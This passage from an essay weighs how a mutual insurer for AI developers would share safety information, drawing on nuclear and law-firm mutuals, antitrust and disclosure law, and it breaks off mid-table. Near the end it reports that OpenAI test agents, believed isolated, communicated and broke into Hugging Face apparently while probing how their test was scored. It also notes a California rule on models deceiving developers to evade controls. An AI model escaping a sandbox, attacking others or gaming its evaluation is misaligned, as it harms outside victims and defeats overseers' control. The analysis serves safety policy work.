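Several other things changed in the same years. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, worked with utility engineers on standard safety guidelines and better ways of finding worn parts. Some states began to pay nuclear plants more if they produced more. In 1988, California fixed a price for electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant that made every extra hour of operation profitable. Devanney argues that the country had built more power stations than it needed, and that much of the rise in output during the 1980s came from growing demand.

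Ownership also became more concentrated. In 1991, 101 utilities owned some share of a nuclear plant. By the time of Taylor and Wolak's paper, ten utilities owned more than 70% of the industry's capacity, and the number of companies operating plants had fallen from 45 in 1995 to 25. Large operators could apply what they learned at one plant to their other plants.

Most of the big mergers happened around 2000, and competitive electricity markets also arrived late, so neither can fully explain the improvement that David and his colleagues had already found by 1996. INPO and the NRC's reforms both began soon after the accident, so their effects are very hard to separate. Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor, which seems reasonable, but they don't estimate how much it contributed.

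The effect of insurance is even harder to isolate. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, presents evidence of a relationship between nuclear insurance premiums and key measures of safety. This suggests that insurers could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which many sceptics doubt they can do. It would not by itself prove that insurance made any plant safer, because premiums and safety would also move together if plants improved for other reasons and insurers then charged them less.

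Gudgel's earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), compares nuclear power with pollution and with cybersecurity in healthcare. It concludes that insurance "can improve the safety posture" of companies working with new technologies, and few sceptics would dispute that it sometimes does. But the nuclear record doesn't isolate how much insurance adds when inspectors and a regulator are already at work, which is what matters for an AI mutual.

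### How closely AI resembles nuclear power

INPO's early members had little to gain from taking risks. Most served their own regions, at prices regulators set to cover their reasonable costs. A utility that skipped maintenance could not take customers from one several states away, and a utility that shared a safety improvement lost nothing to a rival. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers worldwide, and a few months' lead can be worth billions of dollars.

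Taylor and Wolak worry that price spikes in competitive electricity markets will tempt nuclear operators to keep a reactor running when it may have a safety problem. The price was usually $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour at the time, but in Texas it reached $3,000 during the summer of 2011. A 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about $15,000 an hour to run, so its hourly profit is $40,000 at a price of $55 and almost $3 million at $3,000. An owner with a possible safety problem therefore has much more reason to delay a shutdown until the price falls. AI developers racing one another face that sort of temptation more routinely.

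Reactors also change slowly. Most American plants have received or expect 20-year extensions to their licences, which would let them run for almost 60 years, so a lesson about a valve can remain useful for decades. Even so, American operators learned more slowly than French ones because American designs varied while French plants were standardised, according to research by Richard Lester and Mark McCabe that Taylor and Wolak cite. An inspection every two years suits equipment that changes this slowly, but AI developers replace their leading models several times in that period, so an evaluator might finish a report on a model that customers no longer use.

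The nuclear industry also had a licensing regulator from the start. By 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion, and it could close a plant when INPO's warnings failed, as it did at Peach Bottom. American AI developers don't need a federal licence to train or run a model, so an AI mutual might have to deal by itself with a member that ignores its warnings.

The fear that united the nuclear industry may also be weaker in AI. McCarthy's warning about hostages was convincing because the country could replace nuclear power with coal or gas. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, an industry that governments consider too important to shut down, and where banks did little to restrain one another before the 2008 financial crisis. If AI becomes essential to the economy or to national defence, developers might reasonably expect to survive a rival's disaster.

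Trout and his co-authors would give a single AI mutual the jobs that the nuclear industry split between INPO, which judges the plants, and NEIL and ANI, which insure them. The split let INPO concentrate on safety without worrying about whether a bad grade would cost a parent insurer money in premiums or claims. But it left INPO under the control of the companies it inspected. Its founders considered appointing outsiders to the board, but chose industry executives because they expected operators to ignore a board of outsiders.

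Devanney objects that this arrangement lets the largest utilities control a monopoly with no reason to welcome new competitors or keep its costs down. He would have inspectors report directly to the insurers and compete with one another for work, as private inspectors of ships do. Competing inspectors might cost less and be fairer to newcomers, but developers could choose the most lenient one unless the insurers refused to accept its reports. An AI inspectorate built like INPO would have another problem, because there are so few frontier developers that the experts best able to judge one company's work would usually be employees of its closest rivals.

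## What would rival developers and their insurer learn about one another?

If an AI developer has a security flaw, the staff of its mutual need to know about it, because the other members will help pay for any resulting disaster. The developer's rivals mainly need to know how to check their own systems for the same flaw.

Suppose an inspector finds that anyone who stole a certain contractor's password could copy a company's model weights. The details of that weakness are specific to the company, as are its test results and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't). Any member could use the advice to check what contractors' accounts can reach, and sharing it needn't reveal whose account was at fault. The insurer needs the company's name to set its premium, to check that the company fixed the weakness, and to decide later whether a claim came from a fault the company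 had promised to fix. A rival could use the same details to frighten away the company's customers.

Some lessons are harder to separate from the work that produced them. For example, if a developer discovers that a new training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, it can't warn its rivals without telling them something about the method.

### What law firms show their competitors

Large American law firms compete for clients, yet nearly half of the top 200 insure one another against malpractice claims through mutuals. Baker and Swedloff (2017), in *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms*, interviewed 53 people who buy, sell or manage this insurance, including 16 law firms' general counsels or their deputies, nine brokers and eight underwriters (the insurance staff who decide whom to cover and at what price). They found many interviewees through earlier ones, so the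 sample isn't random, and it leaves out anyone who refused to talk. The interviews are good evidence of what the mutuals ask of their members but weaker evidence that the mutuals prevent malpractice, since many of the people who praised them were members.

Law firms that belong to a mutual insurer let partners from rival firms learn about their finances, management, growth plans and possible malpractice claims. At the largest of these mutuals, the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), committees of partners from member firms oversee claims, underwriting and loss prevention. Its senior staff have traditionally come from member firms too. ALAS insures 224 firms with about 79,000 lawyers, according to its *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company*.

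Each firm appoints a partner to deal with ALAS on loss prevention, and advice reaches the firm through that partner. Several general counsels told Baker and Swedloff how much they valued being able to phone ALAS about a difficult conflict of interest and get a considered answer from a former partner at a similar firm. ALAS also analyses its claims records and turns the results into guidance, so members can learn from a lawsuit without reading the file.

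MPC, a much smaller mutual that San Francisco firms founded in the early 1980s, is closer in size to a club of AI developers. It had nine member firms when Baker and Swedloff studied it, and members audited one another every year. An interviewee from outside MPC had heard that the auditors could walk the corridors, pick a lawyer "out of thin air" and ask whether they had read the manual. An executive at a commercial insurer said MPC's members could ask questions that no firm would answer for an ordinary underwriter.

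Some of these mutuals identify a firm by name when they show its claims to competitors. One interviewee said that partners hated to see their claims "up on the board" at a meeting, and that some told their colleagues afterward that they didn't want to be "the poster child" at the next one. INPO's grades cause the same sort of embarrassment among nuclear executives, and it would disappear if members saw only anonymous lessons.

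These mutuals are far more secretive with outsiders. MPC and two other small ones publish no annual reports, and Baker and Swedloff left out many details to protect their sources.

It is unclear whether this openness among members reduces malpractice. One commercial insurance executive told Baker and Swedloff that ALAS's losses were no better or worse than those in the commercial market, while ALAS claims that its recent results are "materially better". Both sell insurance, so both have an interest in the comparison. Even if the losses are equal, the mutuals may have helped, because commercial insurers and brokers began to offer similar advice to compete with them.

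Law firms also risk less by sharing information than AI developers do, because a missed court deadline gives competitors nothing to copy. A developer that shares test results for an unreleased model could reveal to rivals how good their own next models have to be.

### One weakness, followed through a policy

An AI mutual would therefore probably need stricter internal barriers than the law firms have. The table shows one way to divide the information among the mutual's staff, the board that the developers elect, and the members as a whole.

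| Stage | What the staff see | What the board sees | What every member receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Past incidents, finances, safeguards and planned products | A summary of the risk and a proposed premium | The new member's name |
| Model evaluation | Full test results, sometimes for unreleased models | Whether the model met the mutual's standard | Better tests and common ways that models fail |
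| Security inspection | Each weakness and the deadline for repairing it | Which members have overdue repairs | Controls worth adopting |
| Incident notice | What happened, when, and who might sue | The possible cost to the mutual | An urgent warning if others may share the flaw |
| Claim investigation | Computer logs, internal messages and a technical report | The size of the claim and its cause in outline | The cause and the remedy, without the name |
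| Renewal | The year's full record | Proposed changes to the premium or conditions | New standards and total claims |

Suppose the developer with the careless contractor applies to join. The staff review its history and safeguards, much as ALAS reviews a law firm's management and past claims before admitting it. They then test its models. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers run or require performance tests and red-teaming, and use the scores to help set prices. They also suggest chaos testing where it suits the system, which means deliberately breaking one part to see how the rest performs. The board can judge whether the company is an acceptable risk without seeing the models' answers.

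The security inspector finds the contractor's account in March and gives the developer 30 days to restrict it. The board hears about the problem only if the developer misses the deadline. Other members get a bulletin about contractors' accounts. The staff might delay it until the developer has restricted the account, so that a thief can't use the bulletin to find the weakness.

An annual inspection might miss weaknesses that appear between visits. Trout reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information they need. An AI mutual could do the same, but it might have to get its data from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rent computing power to AI developers and also compete with them.

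In June someone uses the password to copy the weights. The developer notifies the mutual, whose staff estimate the possible claims and check whether other members are in immediate danger. If victims later sue, investigators will need the logs and messages that show whether the developer ever restricted the account. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. This would make it harder for lawyers to keep the cause from being written down, as some have done after cyberattacks.

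At the law-firm mutuals, partners from other member firms may help handle a claim. One general counsel liked being able to call a colleague they had known for 25 years instead of a commercial insurer. At an AI mutual, the same practice would mean a rival's engineer reading a developer's internal messages, so it would be wiser for the mutual's staff to investigate and share only their conclusions with members.

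### Why a developer would keep quiet

Sharing losses gives developers some reason to help one another. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects that developers liable for one another's catastrophes would want to share alignment tools, which are methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend. He cites the law-firm mutuals as an example of rivals joining together in this way. But everyone would share the benefit of a good tool that one developer gave away, while a developer that admitted a weakness might suffer most of the consequences itself.

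Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. To judge how dangerous a model is, the mutual's staff may need to know, months before its release, how the developer trained it and what it can do. Security is another concern, because a file listing every frontier developer's unrepaired weaknesses would be very attractive to spies and criminals, and a single theft from the mutual could expose all its members. A written report of a known flaw might also help victims prove that the developer had been negligent.

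Developers would also worry that reporting problems would raise their premiums. In the earlier example, each of five members pays $20 million a year to insure against a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss. Suppose one member reports a near miss, and the mutual concludes that the member's risk is really 2%. Its premium would rise by $4 million a year if all members paid the same rate, $12 million if premiums were half risk-rated, and $20 million if they were fully risk-rated. Tying premiums more closely to risk therefore gives members more reason to hide problems as well as more reason to be careful.

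ALAS avoids much of this difficulty by charging every firm the same price per lawyer for the same limit and deductible. A firm that admits to a weak procedure doesn't pay extra for it, but careful firms subsidise careless ones. A commercial insurance executive told Baker and Swedloff that firms with spotless records could pay about 30% to 35% less elsewhere. Still, ALAS reports that it has kept at least 98% of its business at each annual renewal for 20 years. The three smaller mutuals start from a flat rate for their lower layers of cover and adjust it for unusually good or bad claims records, so past losses affect the price more directly than admissions do.

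The worst outcome for a developer would be to lose its cover altogether. Malpractice policies generally cover claims that arrive during the policy period, and insurers often refuse to cover problems that the customer already knew about when the policy began. One general counsel used the term "horror story" for a dispute between the law firm Pepper Hamilton and its commercial insurers over whether the firm should have reported a claim in an earlier year. Baker and Swedloff found that the mutuals reassure their members by promising not to contest claims on such technicalities. An AI mutual would have to make a similar promise that developers believed, or they would ask their lawyers before telling it anything.

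### Safeguards between competitors

The mutual could hire independent assessors to run its tests and inspections and report only their conclusions to its directors. The assessors could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. This would protect the developer's secrets but leave the mutual with less evidence if a dispute arose later.

Separating the staff from the directors would be hard. ALAS benefits from employing people who have worked inside law firms, and an AI mutual would want former employees of the developers for the same reason. Many of them may still own shares in their old employer. The mutual could require them to sell those shares or keep them away from the files of their old employer's competitors, but it might soon run out of qualified people.

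Anonymous bulletins also work less well in a small mutual. When ALAS circulates a lesson from one of its members, a reader at another member firm knows it could have come from any of 223 others. In a mutual of five developers, there would be only four possible sources, and a technical detail might rule out three of them. The staff could describe a test to run without mentioning the incident behind it, or combine several cases in one bulletin, but either would weaken the warning somewhat. If a flaw threatened everyone, speed would matter more than anonymity, and the mutual should agree with its members in advance on when it may identify a company.

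If the board saw a list naming the members with overdue repairs, without the technical details, it could still use embarrassment to press them. Directors could also vote on tougher conditions, but they would learn little that their own companies could exploit.

A mutual also needs penalties for members that report late. Suppose reporting a near miss promptly would add $12 million to a member's premium, and the mutual's staff would discover a quarter of unreported near misses. Staying silent would be cheaper on average unless discovery cost the member more than $48 million. The mutual could raise the penalty, improve its inspections, or waive the extra premium for members that report within a few days and fix the fault. The waiver seems best for near misses, because a member that fixes its fault has reduced its risk.

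A larger deductible would be a better penalty for late notice than cancelling the policy, because it would punish the developer while leaving most of the victims' cover in place.

### What competition law allows

Companies that discuss their products and release dates with rivals risk breaking competition law, even if they mean well. American insurers are partly exempt under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which shields the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it. Trout thinks the government could encourage an AI mutual just by signalling that it won't oppose the idea.

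The exemption covers insurance activities, so it would not protect everything a developers' mutual did. In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court decided that an insurer was not engaged in the business of insurance when it asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. An AI mutual that pooled claims data to set premiums would have a good case for the exemption, but inspections by rival developers might fall outside it. The inspections would then have to comply with ordinary antitrust law, which would not automatically prohibit them.

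The rule that boycotts aren't exempt is narrow. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Court said that insurers engage in a boycott when they refuse unrelated business to get the terms they want, but that jointly insisting on certain policy terms is not in itself a boycott. A mutual that demanded a safeguard before insuring a model would therefore face less legal risk than one that used its cover to force a rival out of some other market.

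Excluding a company altogether is riskier still. ALAS originally refused to admit New York firms, but they were able to form their own mutual. If the law required insurance and only one mutual sold it, an excluded AI developer might have to close.

Moving offshore would probably make the mutual's position worse. An insurer in Bermuda that no American state regulated would have a weak claim to the exemption. *Hartford* also allowed American courts to apply antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was aimed at the American market. A captive in Vermont, such as MPC, has a stronger claim because Vermont regulates it. But Vermont's regulation might not be enough to exempt business with members in California, since the Court held in 1960 that one state's control over an insurer's mail-order business in other states didn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't protect against European competition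 law.

Outside the exemption, courts generally weigh the benefits of sharing information against the harm to competition. Current prices, costs and release plans are the riskiest to share. Old or combined data is safer, particularly if an independent body collects it and competitors never see one another's figures. The barriers that protect developers' secrets would therefore also reduce the antitrust risk.

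Agreements to delay products are much harder to defend. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures, but the Supreme Court refused to accept a defence that rested on competition itself being harmful. Five developers that agreed to hold back their next models for three months would face the same objection. It would be legally safer for the mutual's staff to refuse to insure a model until it passed a published test, and leave its developer to decide what to do. A court might still see that as a disguised agreement to delay if the rivals on the board had written the test to slow everyone down. The limited government waiver that Anthropic suggested for talks on standards would be a more secure solution.

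Rivals can also use joint safety work to hide an agreement to do less about safety. In 1969 American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of using a joint programme to delay pollution controls. A mutual should therefore leave each member free to adopt stronger safeguards than the others want.

### What developers already share

Frontier developers can exchange some safety information without a mutual through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, but sharing is voluntary. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members at the time signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent a year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing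 Agreement*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects on which the agreement lets members share information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, including who might be trying to break into a model and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

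The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Rivals need most of this information to protect themselves. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive, because a developer that warns its competitors about one also reveals how advanced its model is. The agreement covers these capabilities too, which suggests that developers will accept some commercial risk for the sake of safety.

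The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage information sharing, so the agreement hasn't removed every obstacle. The Forum also distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, which requires a company to tell an authority what happened within a set period. Notice to a mutual would be closer to incident reporting, because the developer would have to give it, the mutual's staff could check it, and the developer could lose money by staying silent.

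If the Forum already spreads lessons well, a mutual would add less to what developers learn from one another than its supporters hope. It could send its bulletins through the Forum. Its main contribution would be finding out what developers had chosen not to share, including developers outside the Forum, such as xAI.

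## How much of that information would reach the public?

A mutual would publish very little of its safety information. Its staff might know that a developer had left a contractor's account open to thieves for three months, but insurance law would not normally oblige them to tell anyone except their regulator. The public would depend on documents that the mutual or its members had to give to others, such as rating agencies, investors, government departments or courts.

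### Insurance filings and where the mutual is based

Each year, an ordinary American insurer files public accounts of its premiums, claims, reserves and reinsurance with state regulators. In many states it must also file its rates and the wording of its policies, which is how the review cited by Bloomberg Law could count AI exclusions across 49 states. These filings would let outsiders see what an AI policy covered, roughly what it cost and whether the insurer could pay, but not how safe a particular customer was.

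A mutual could avoid much of this disclosure by being licensed as a captive. States normally excuse captives from filing their policy wording and rates, because their customers own them and supposedly need less protection. Vermont, a leading home for American captives, also keeps their annual reports and its own examinations of them confidential.

Vermont exempts the annual reports of risk retention groups from confidentiality. Risk retention groups are member-owned liability insurers that federal law allows to operate across the country with one state's licence. AI developers might want this form for their mutual to avoid seeking a licence in every state. Their choice of legal form could therefore determine whether outsiders can read the mutual's accounts.

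Basing the mutual in Bermuda could keep more of this information from the public. Bermuda's regulator publishes the accounts of large commercial insurers but not those of captives, so if the mutual were licensed as a captive, outsiders would see only what it or its members chose to release. NEIL, the nuclear mutual, is a Bermuda company that operates from Delaware, where it has held a captive insurance licence since 1988.

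### What a rating report reveals

A rating agency can publish what it learns about an insurer even if the insurer has a Bermuda address. *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited Request for Generic Determinations* (Ripsom, 2004), which NEIL's general counsel sent to the NRC, includes a full AM Best report that anyone can now read. The report lists NEIL's main reinsurers and gives its surplus as $2.89 billion at the end of 2002. AM Best estimates that a single accident could cost NEIL up to $3.24 billion, of which reinsurers would pay $1 billion.

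The report contains almost nothing about the safety of any plant. For example, NEIL first set aside $32 million for losses from 2001 and had raised its estimate to $46.4 million a year later. The report shows that those losses cost more than NEIL expected, but not which plants had them or what went wrong.

The report also lists NEIL's directors, including its vice chairman, H. Peter Burg, who was then chief executive of FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. FirstEnergy later fought NEIL over a $200 million claim for damage at that plant. Burg died before the arbitration, and there is no evidence that he influenced the claim. Still, anyone judging an AI mutual's independence would want to know which developers' executives sat on its board, and a rating report might be the easiest place to find out.

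### What investors learn

Publicly traded companies have to tell investors about financially important risks and events. American utilities, for instance, report the largest sum that NEIL could demand from them. AI developers with public shareholders might have to do the same, and Anthropic has already warned investors in its IPO filing about gaps in its insurance.

But securities law protects shareholders, and a serious safety failure may cost them little. For a developer worth $1 trillion, the $400 million share of a rival's accident in the earlier five-member example would be 0.04% of its value, so its lawyers could reasonably decide that investors didn't need to know. A near miss that cost nothing would be even easier to leave out of its disclosures.

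American listed companies must also report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule could cover the theft of a developer's model weights, but it might not cover an attack by the developer's own model on another company's computers.

### What it means that a company has cover

Even if everything else stayed secret, the public might learn whether a developer had insurance. Suppose one in five developers is dangerously careless, and the mutual refuses to insure 60% of the careless ones and mistakenly refuses 5% of the others. Someone who learns that a developer is insured should lower their estimate that it is careless from 20% to about 10%, or raise it to 75% if they learn that the mutual refused it.

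The public would learn much more from a refusal than from an acceptance. The mutual might therefore be reluctant to refuse anyone, since customers and investors would see a refusal as a verdict on the company. It could raise the premium or the deductible instead, which outsiders wouldn't notice. If it never refused anyone, the public would learn nothing about a company's safety from news that it had cover.

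If insurance were voluntary, a company might go without it because it was rich enough not to need it. A mandate would make it easier to interpret why a company was uninsured, particularly if the government published a register of insured developers and removed a company as soon as it lost its policy.

### The INPO reports that the NRC kept secret

Safety information that a mutual gives to the government may stay secret. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It doesn't apply to private organisations, so nobody could use it to obtain a document that only the mutual held. Agencies can also withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information under Exemption 4 of the Act.

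A dispute over reports by INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, tested how far this exemption protects voluntary safety reports. INPO gave the NRC its reports on significant events, which drew on candid accounts from plant employees, on condition that the NRC wouldn't release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for the reports, and the NRC refused.

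The case moved between a district court and an appeals court for eight years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the district court twice sided with the NRC, and appeal judges twice found too little evidence that releasing the reports would do harm. Under the test they used, which came from a 1974 case, business information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

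In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit appeals court voted seven to four to limit that test to information that companies have to supply. The court decided that information a company supplies voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't normally make it public. INPO's reports met this standard, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

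The NRC could have demanded this kind of information, but the court treated the reports as voluntary because INPO had chosen to send them. This gives both the agency and the company a reason to prefer informal sharing, since the agency gets candid reports without having to compel them and the company gets more secrecy than it could expect for a compulsory report.

INPO's reports were the nuclear industry's closest equivalent to the bulletins that an AI mutual would send its members. Unlike the grades INPO gave individual plants, the reports were meant to teach the whole industry, but the public had no right to see them. Operators had to file separate reports of certain events with the NRC, and those were routinely public.

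### How the Supreme Court widened the exemption

In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to keep compulsory reports secret too. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the federal government how much individual grocery shops received from food-stamp purchases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports that six justices rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. They didn't decide whether that promise is necessary.

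Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues would have kept a weaker requirement, that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business. Breyer thought a disclosure that would "simply embarrass the information's owner" should not be enough.

Suppose a federal agency orders an AI developer to report a near miss and promises to keep the report private. Before 2019, the agency would usually have needed evidence to withhold the report from the public, showing that its release would harm the developer's competitive position or the government's ability to get reliable reports. Now the agency mostly needs to show that the developer had kept the report private. It could therefore withhold an embarrassing safety record even if rivals would gain nothing from reading it.

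Requesters could point to a 2016 amendment to the Act, which lets agencies withhold most exempt records only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The amendment may restore part of the old requirement, but judges have disagreed about how it applies to business information. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring publication of AI incident reports.

### What NEIL asked the NRC to withhold

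In its January 2004 request, NEIL asked the NRC to confirm that a new kind of policy met NRC rules. The policy would help pay for dismantling plants after they closed. Ripsom left most of the details public, including a draft of the policy, even though it was marked "Privileged and Confidential". In his example, a plant would cost $1.4 billion to dismantle. The owner would pay a $160 million premium, and NEIL's new subsidiary would pay 60% of the costs above a $50 million deductible, up to $460 million.

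Ripsom asked the NRC to withhold one appendix, which applied NEIL's pricing model to a prospective customer. He said in an affidavit that releasing it would probably cause substantial harm to NEIL's competitive position. But he noted in the request that commercial insurers had not offered suitable policies, so he was presumably worried about future competitors.

Six months later an NRC official relied on NEIL's statements and agreed to withhold the six pages, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure* (2004). The official warned that the NRC might reconsider if somebody requested the appendix under the Freedom of Information Act.

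The public could therefore read what the insurance would cover but not how NEIL would price it for a real plant. Disclosure would probably be similar for an AI mutual that needed a government agency to approve its policies. Outsiders could check, for instance, whether its policies excluded cyberattacks, but not whether it charged careless developers more.

### Lawsuits and private arbitration

People who sue an AI developer can demand documents that journalists can't. American federal courts make a defendant hand over any insurance policy that might pay the judgment, so victims would learn the policy limit early. They could also ask for the developer's logs, internal messages, and warnings from the mutual. But the public might see little of this, because judges often let companies keep sensitive documents out of the public record, and many cases settle before trial.

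A developer and its mutual would be more likely to settle their disputes in private arbitration. FirstEnergy and NEIL did this after engineers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel cap at Davis-Besse. The Toledo Blade (2007) reports that FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million civil fine and a $28 million criminal fine for withholding information about the damage.

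FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, had accepted responsibility when it explained the damage to the NRC. It said it had failed to carry out its own programme for preventing acid corrosion. If it had followed the programme, it would have found the leak before the plant's refuelling shutdown in 2000.

That explanation was awkward for the insurance claim. FENOC's president, Hagan, explained in *Response to Demand for Information* (2007) that the policy covered only "a sudden and fortuitous event", so the company had to show that nobody could have expected the damage. It hired experts to support its case. In a December 2006 report, the consultancy Exponent concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. Another expert, Roger Mattson, argued that nobody could have predicted the damage, even if workers had cleaned the reactor's cap in 2000.

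FENOC had Exponent's report for about ten weeks before the NRC heard of it. On 23 February 2007 Ripsom, who had become NEIL's chief executive, wrote to FENOC that the report raised a possible safety concern. That same day, according to an NRC chronology, FENOC told the NRC inspectors stationed at the plant. It later sent the NRC a copy of Ripsom's letter.

The public learned of the report through the regulator, the NRC. At the NRC's request, FENOC gave it a copy on 20 March, which the NRC put in its online library. By April someone at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had read the report there and was drafting questions to Ripsom, in the group's *FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse Report* (2007).

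FENOC at first refused to hand over Mattson's report because it was part of the arbitration, according to a note by NRC staff. It dropped its refusal on 4 May. Ten days later the NRC issued a formal demand for information, which appears with the other letters in the NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2007* (2007).

The delay doesn't seem to have endangered anyone. The NRC concluded from its first calls with the companies that the report contained nothing it didn't already know, and that the inspections it already required would find cracks before serious corrosion developed. But until the NRC knew about the report, only the parties to a private dispute could judge whether the report mattered for other plants.

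Hagan wrote to the NRC that no rule had required FENOC to report the document, but that it should have done so in December 2006 or earlier. He promised to check future reports from commercial disputes for safety information. Anyone can read his letter because FirstEnergy attached it to a securities filing. FirstEnergy dropped its claim in December 2007, as Claims Journal reported, so the arbitrators never decided which account of the damage was right.

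The dispute offers some support for a mutual, since NEIL's letter started the events that made the report public. But NEIL stood to save $200 million if FENOC's experts were wrong, so safety may not have been its only motive. NEIL also wrote to its member, not to the public, and the report became public because FENOC told the resident inspectors and the NRC then insisted on seeing it. American AI developers have no federal inspectors on their premises.

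Insurance also gave FENOC a reason to argue that the damage was sudden and unforeseeable, even though the NRC needed to know what the company should have done differently. An AI developer would have the same incentive if its policy excluded faults it already knew about.

### What developers must disclose anyway

AI developers already have some duties to disclose safety information, whether or not they have insurance.

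| Law | What goes to government | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company | The developer's safety framework, a report on each new model and, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The developer's safety framework and yearly reports by a new state office |
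| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where these are needed to manage serious risks |

California requires its largest developers to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken their security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The public can't request these incident reports under the state's public-records law.

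Suppose a thief uses the careless contractor's password to copy a developer's model weights. California counts this as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it there. Developers that follow the EU's stricter code of practice must report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, to the European Commission's AI Office within five days. The public would still have no general right to read the report.

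California requires developers to report one kind of near miss to the state. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody is hurt, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The public will see such cases only in the yearly summary, which officials may have to keep vague because there are so few frontier developers that details could identify them.

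New York is placing its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance. The same department could therefore receive a developer's incident reports and supervise a mutual that sold policies in the state. It would be well placed to notice if a developer gave it and the mutual different accounts, as FENOC gave the NRC and NEIL.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could help outsiders find out whether a developer is doing what it promised in the safety framework it wrote for itself. An audit would be much less useful to them if they saw only a statement that it had taken place, without the auditor's findings.

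According to Trout, laws that make companies report breaches have left cyber insurers and their customers less room to hide damaging incidents. He calls California's law a step in the right direction and welcomes its protection for whistleblowers. That protection could matter a great deal, as the whistleblowers at Peach Bottom showed.

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

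Two outside organisations also investigated and published their reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while OpenAI believed they were isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

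If OpenAI had belonged to a mutual, the mutual's staff could have sent an urgent bulletin to OpenAI's rivals on 21 July, about five weeks before the public reports came out. The bulletin might have told them to check whether agents in their own tests could contact one another or reach outside computers, and to search their records for signs that this had already happened.

The bulletin probably wouldn't have included OpenAI's name or the number of agents involved. Its readers could have guessed the company once Hugging Face's announcement was public, but nobody outside the mutual would have received the bulletin. The public reports gave customers, lawmakers and independent researchers the developer's name, the scale of the attack and an outside explanation of the agents' behaviour.

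This was an unusually favourable case for disclosure because the victim was an outside company. Hugging Face had its own customers to warn and no duty to protect OpenAI's secrets. If OpenAI had stopped the agents before they left its network, no outsider would have known to ask. If the agents had broken into another member of the mutual, the two companies might have settled the matter privately.

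It is also unclear whether California's law required a report. The attack wasn't known to have killed or injured anyone, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on whether the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

A mutual might have delayed the public reports. Liability policies usually forbid customers from admitting fault without the insurer's consent, so OpenAI might have needed permission to publish its findings. The mutual could remove this obstacle by guaranteeing in its founding rules that members won't lose cover for publishing an honest account of an incident.

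### Who would see what

The table shows what each audience would probably see if the mutual were a captive with no duty to publish its accounts, and if it kept its members' secrets from one another in the way the previous section suggested.

| Information | Mutual's staff | Rival developers | Government | Victims who sue | The public |
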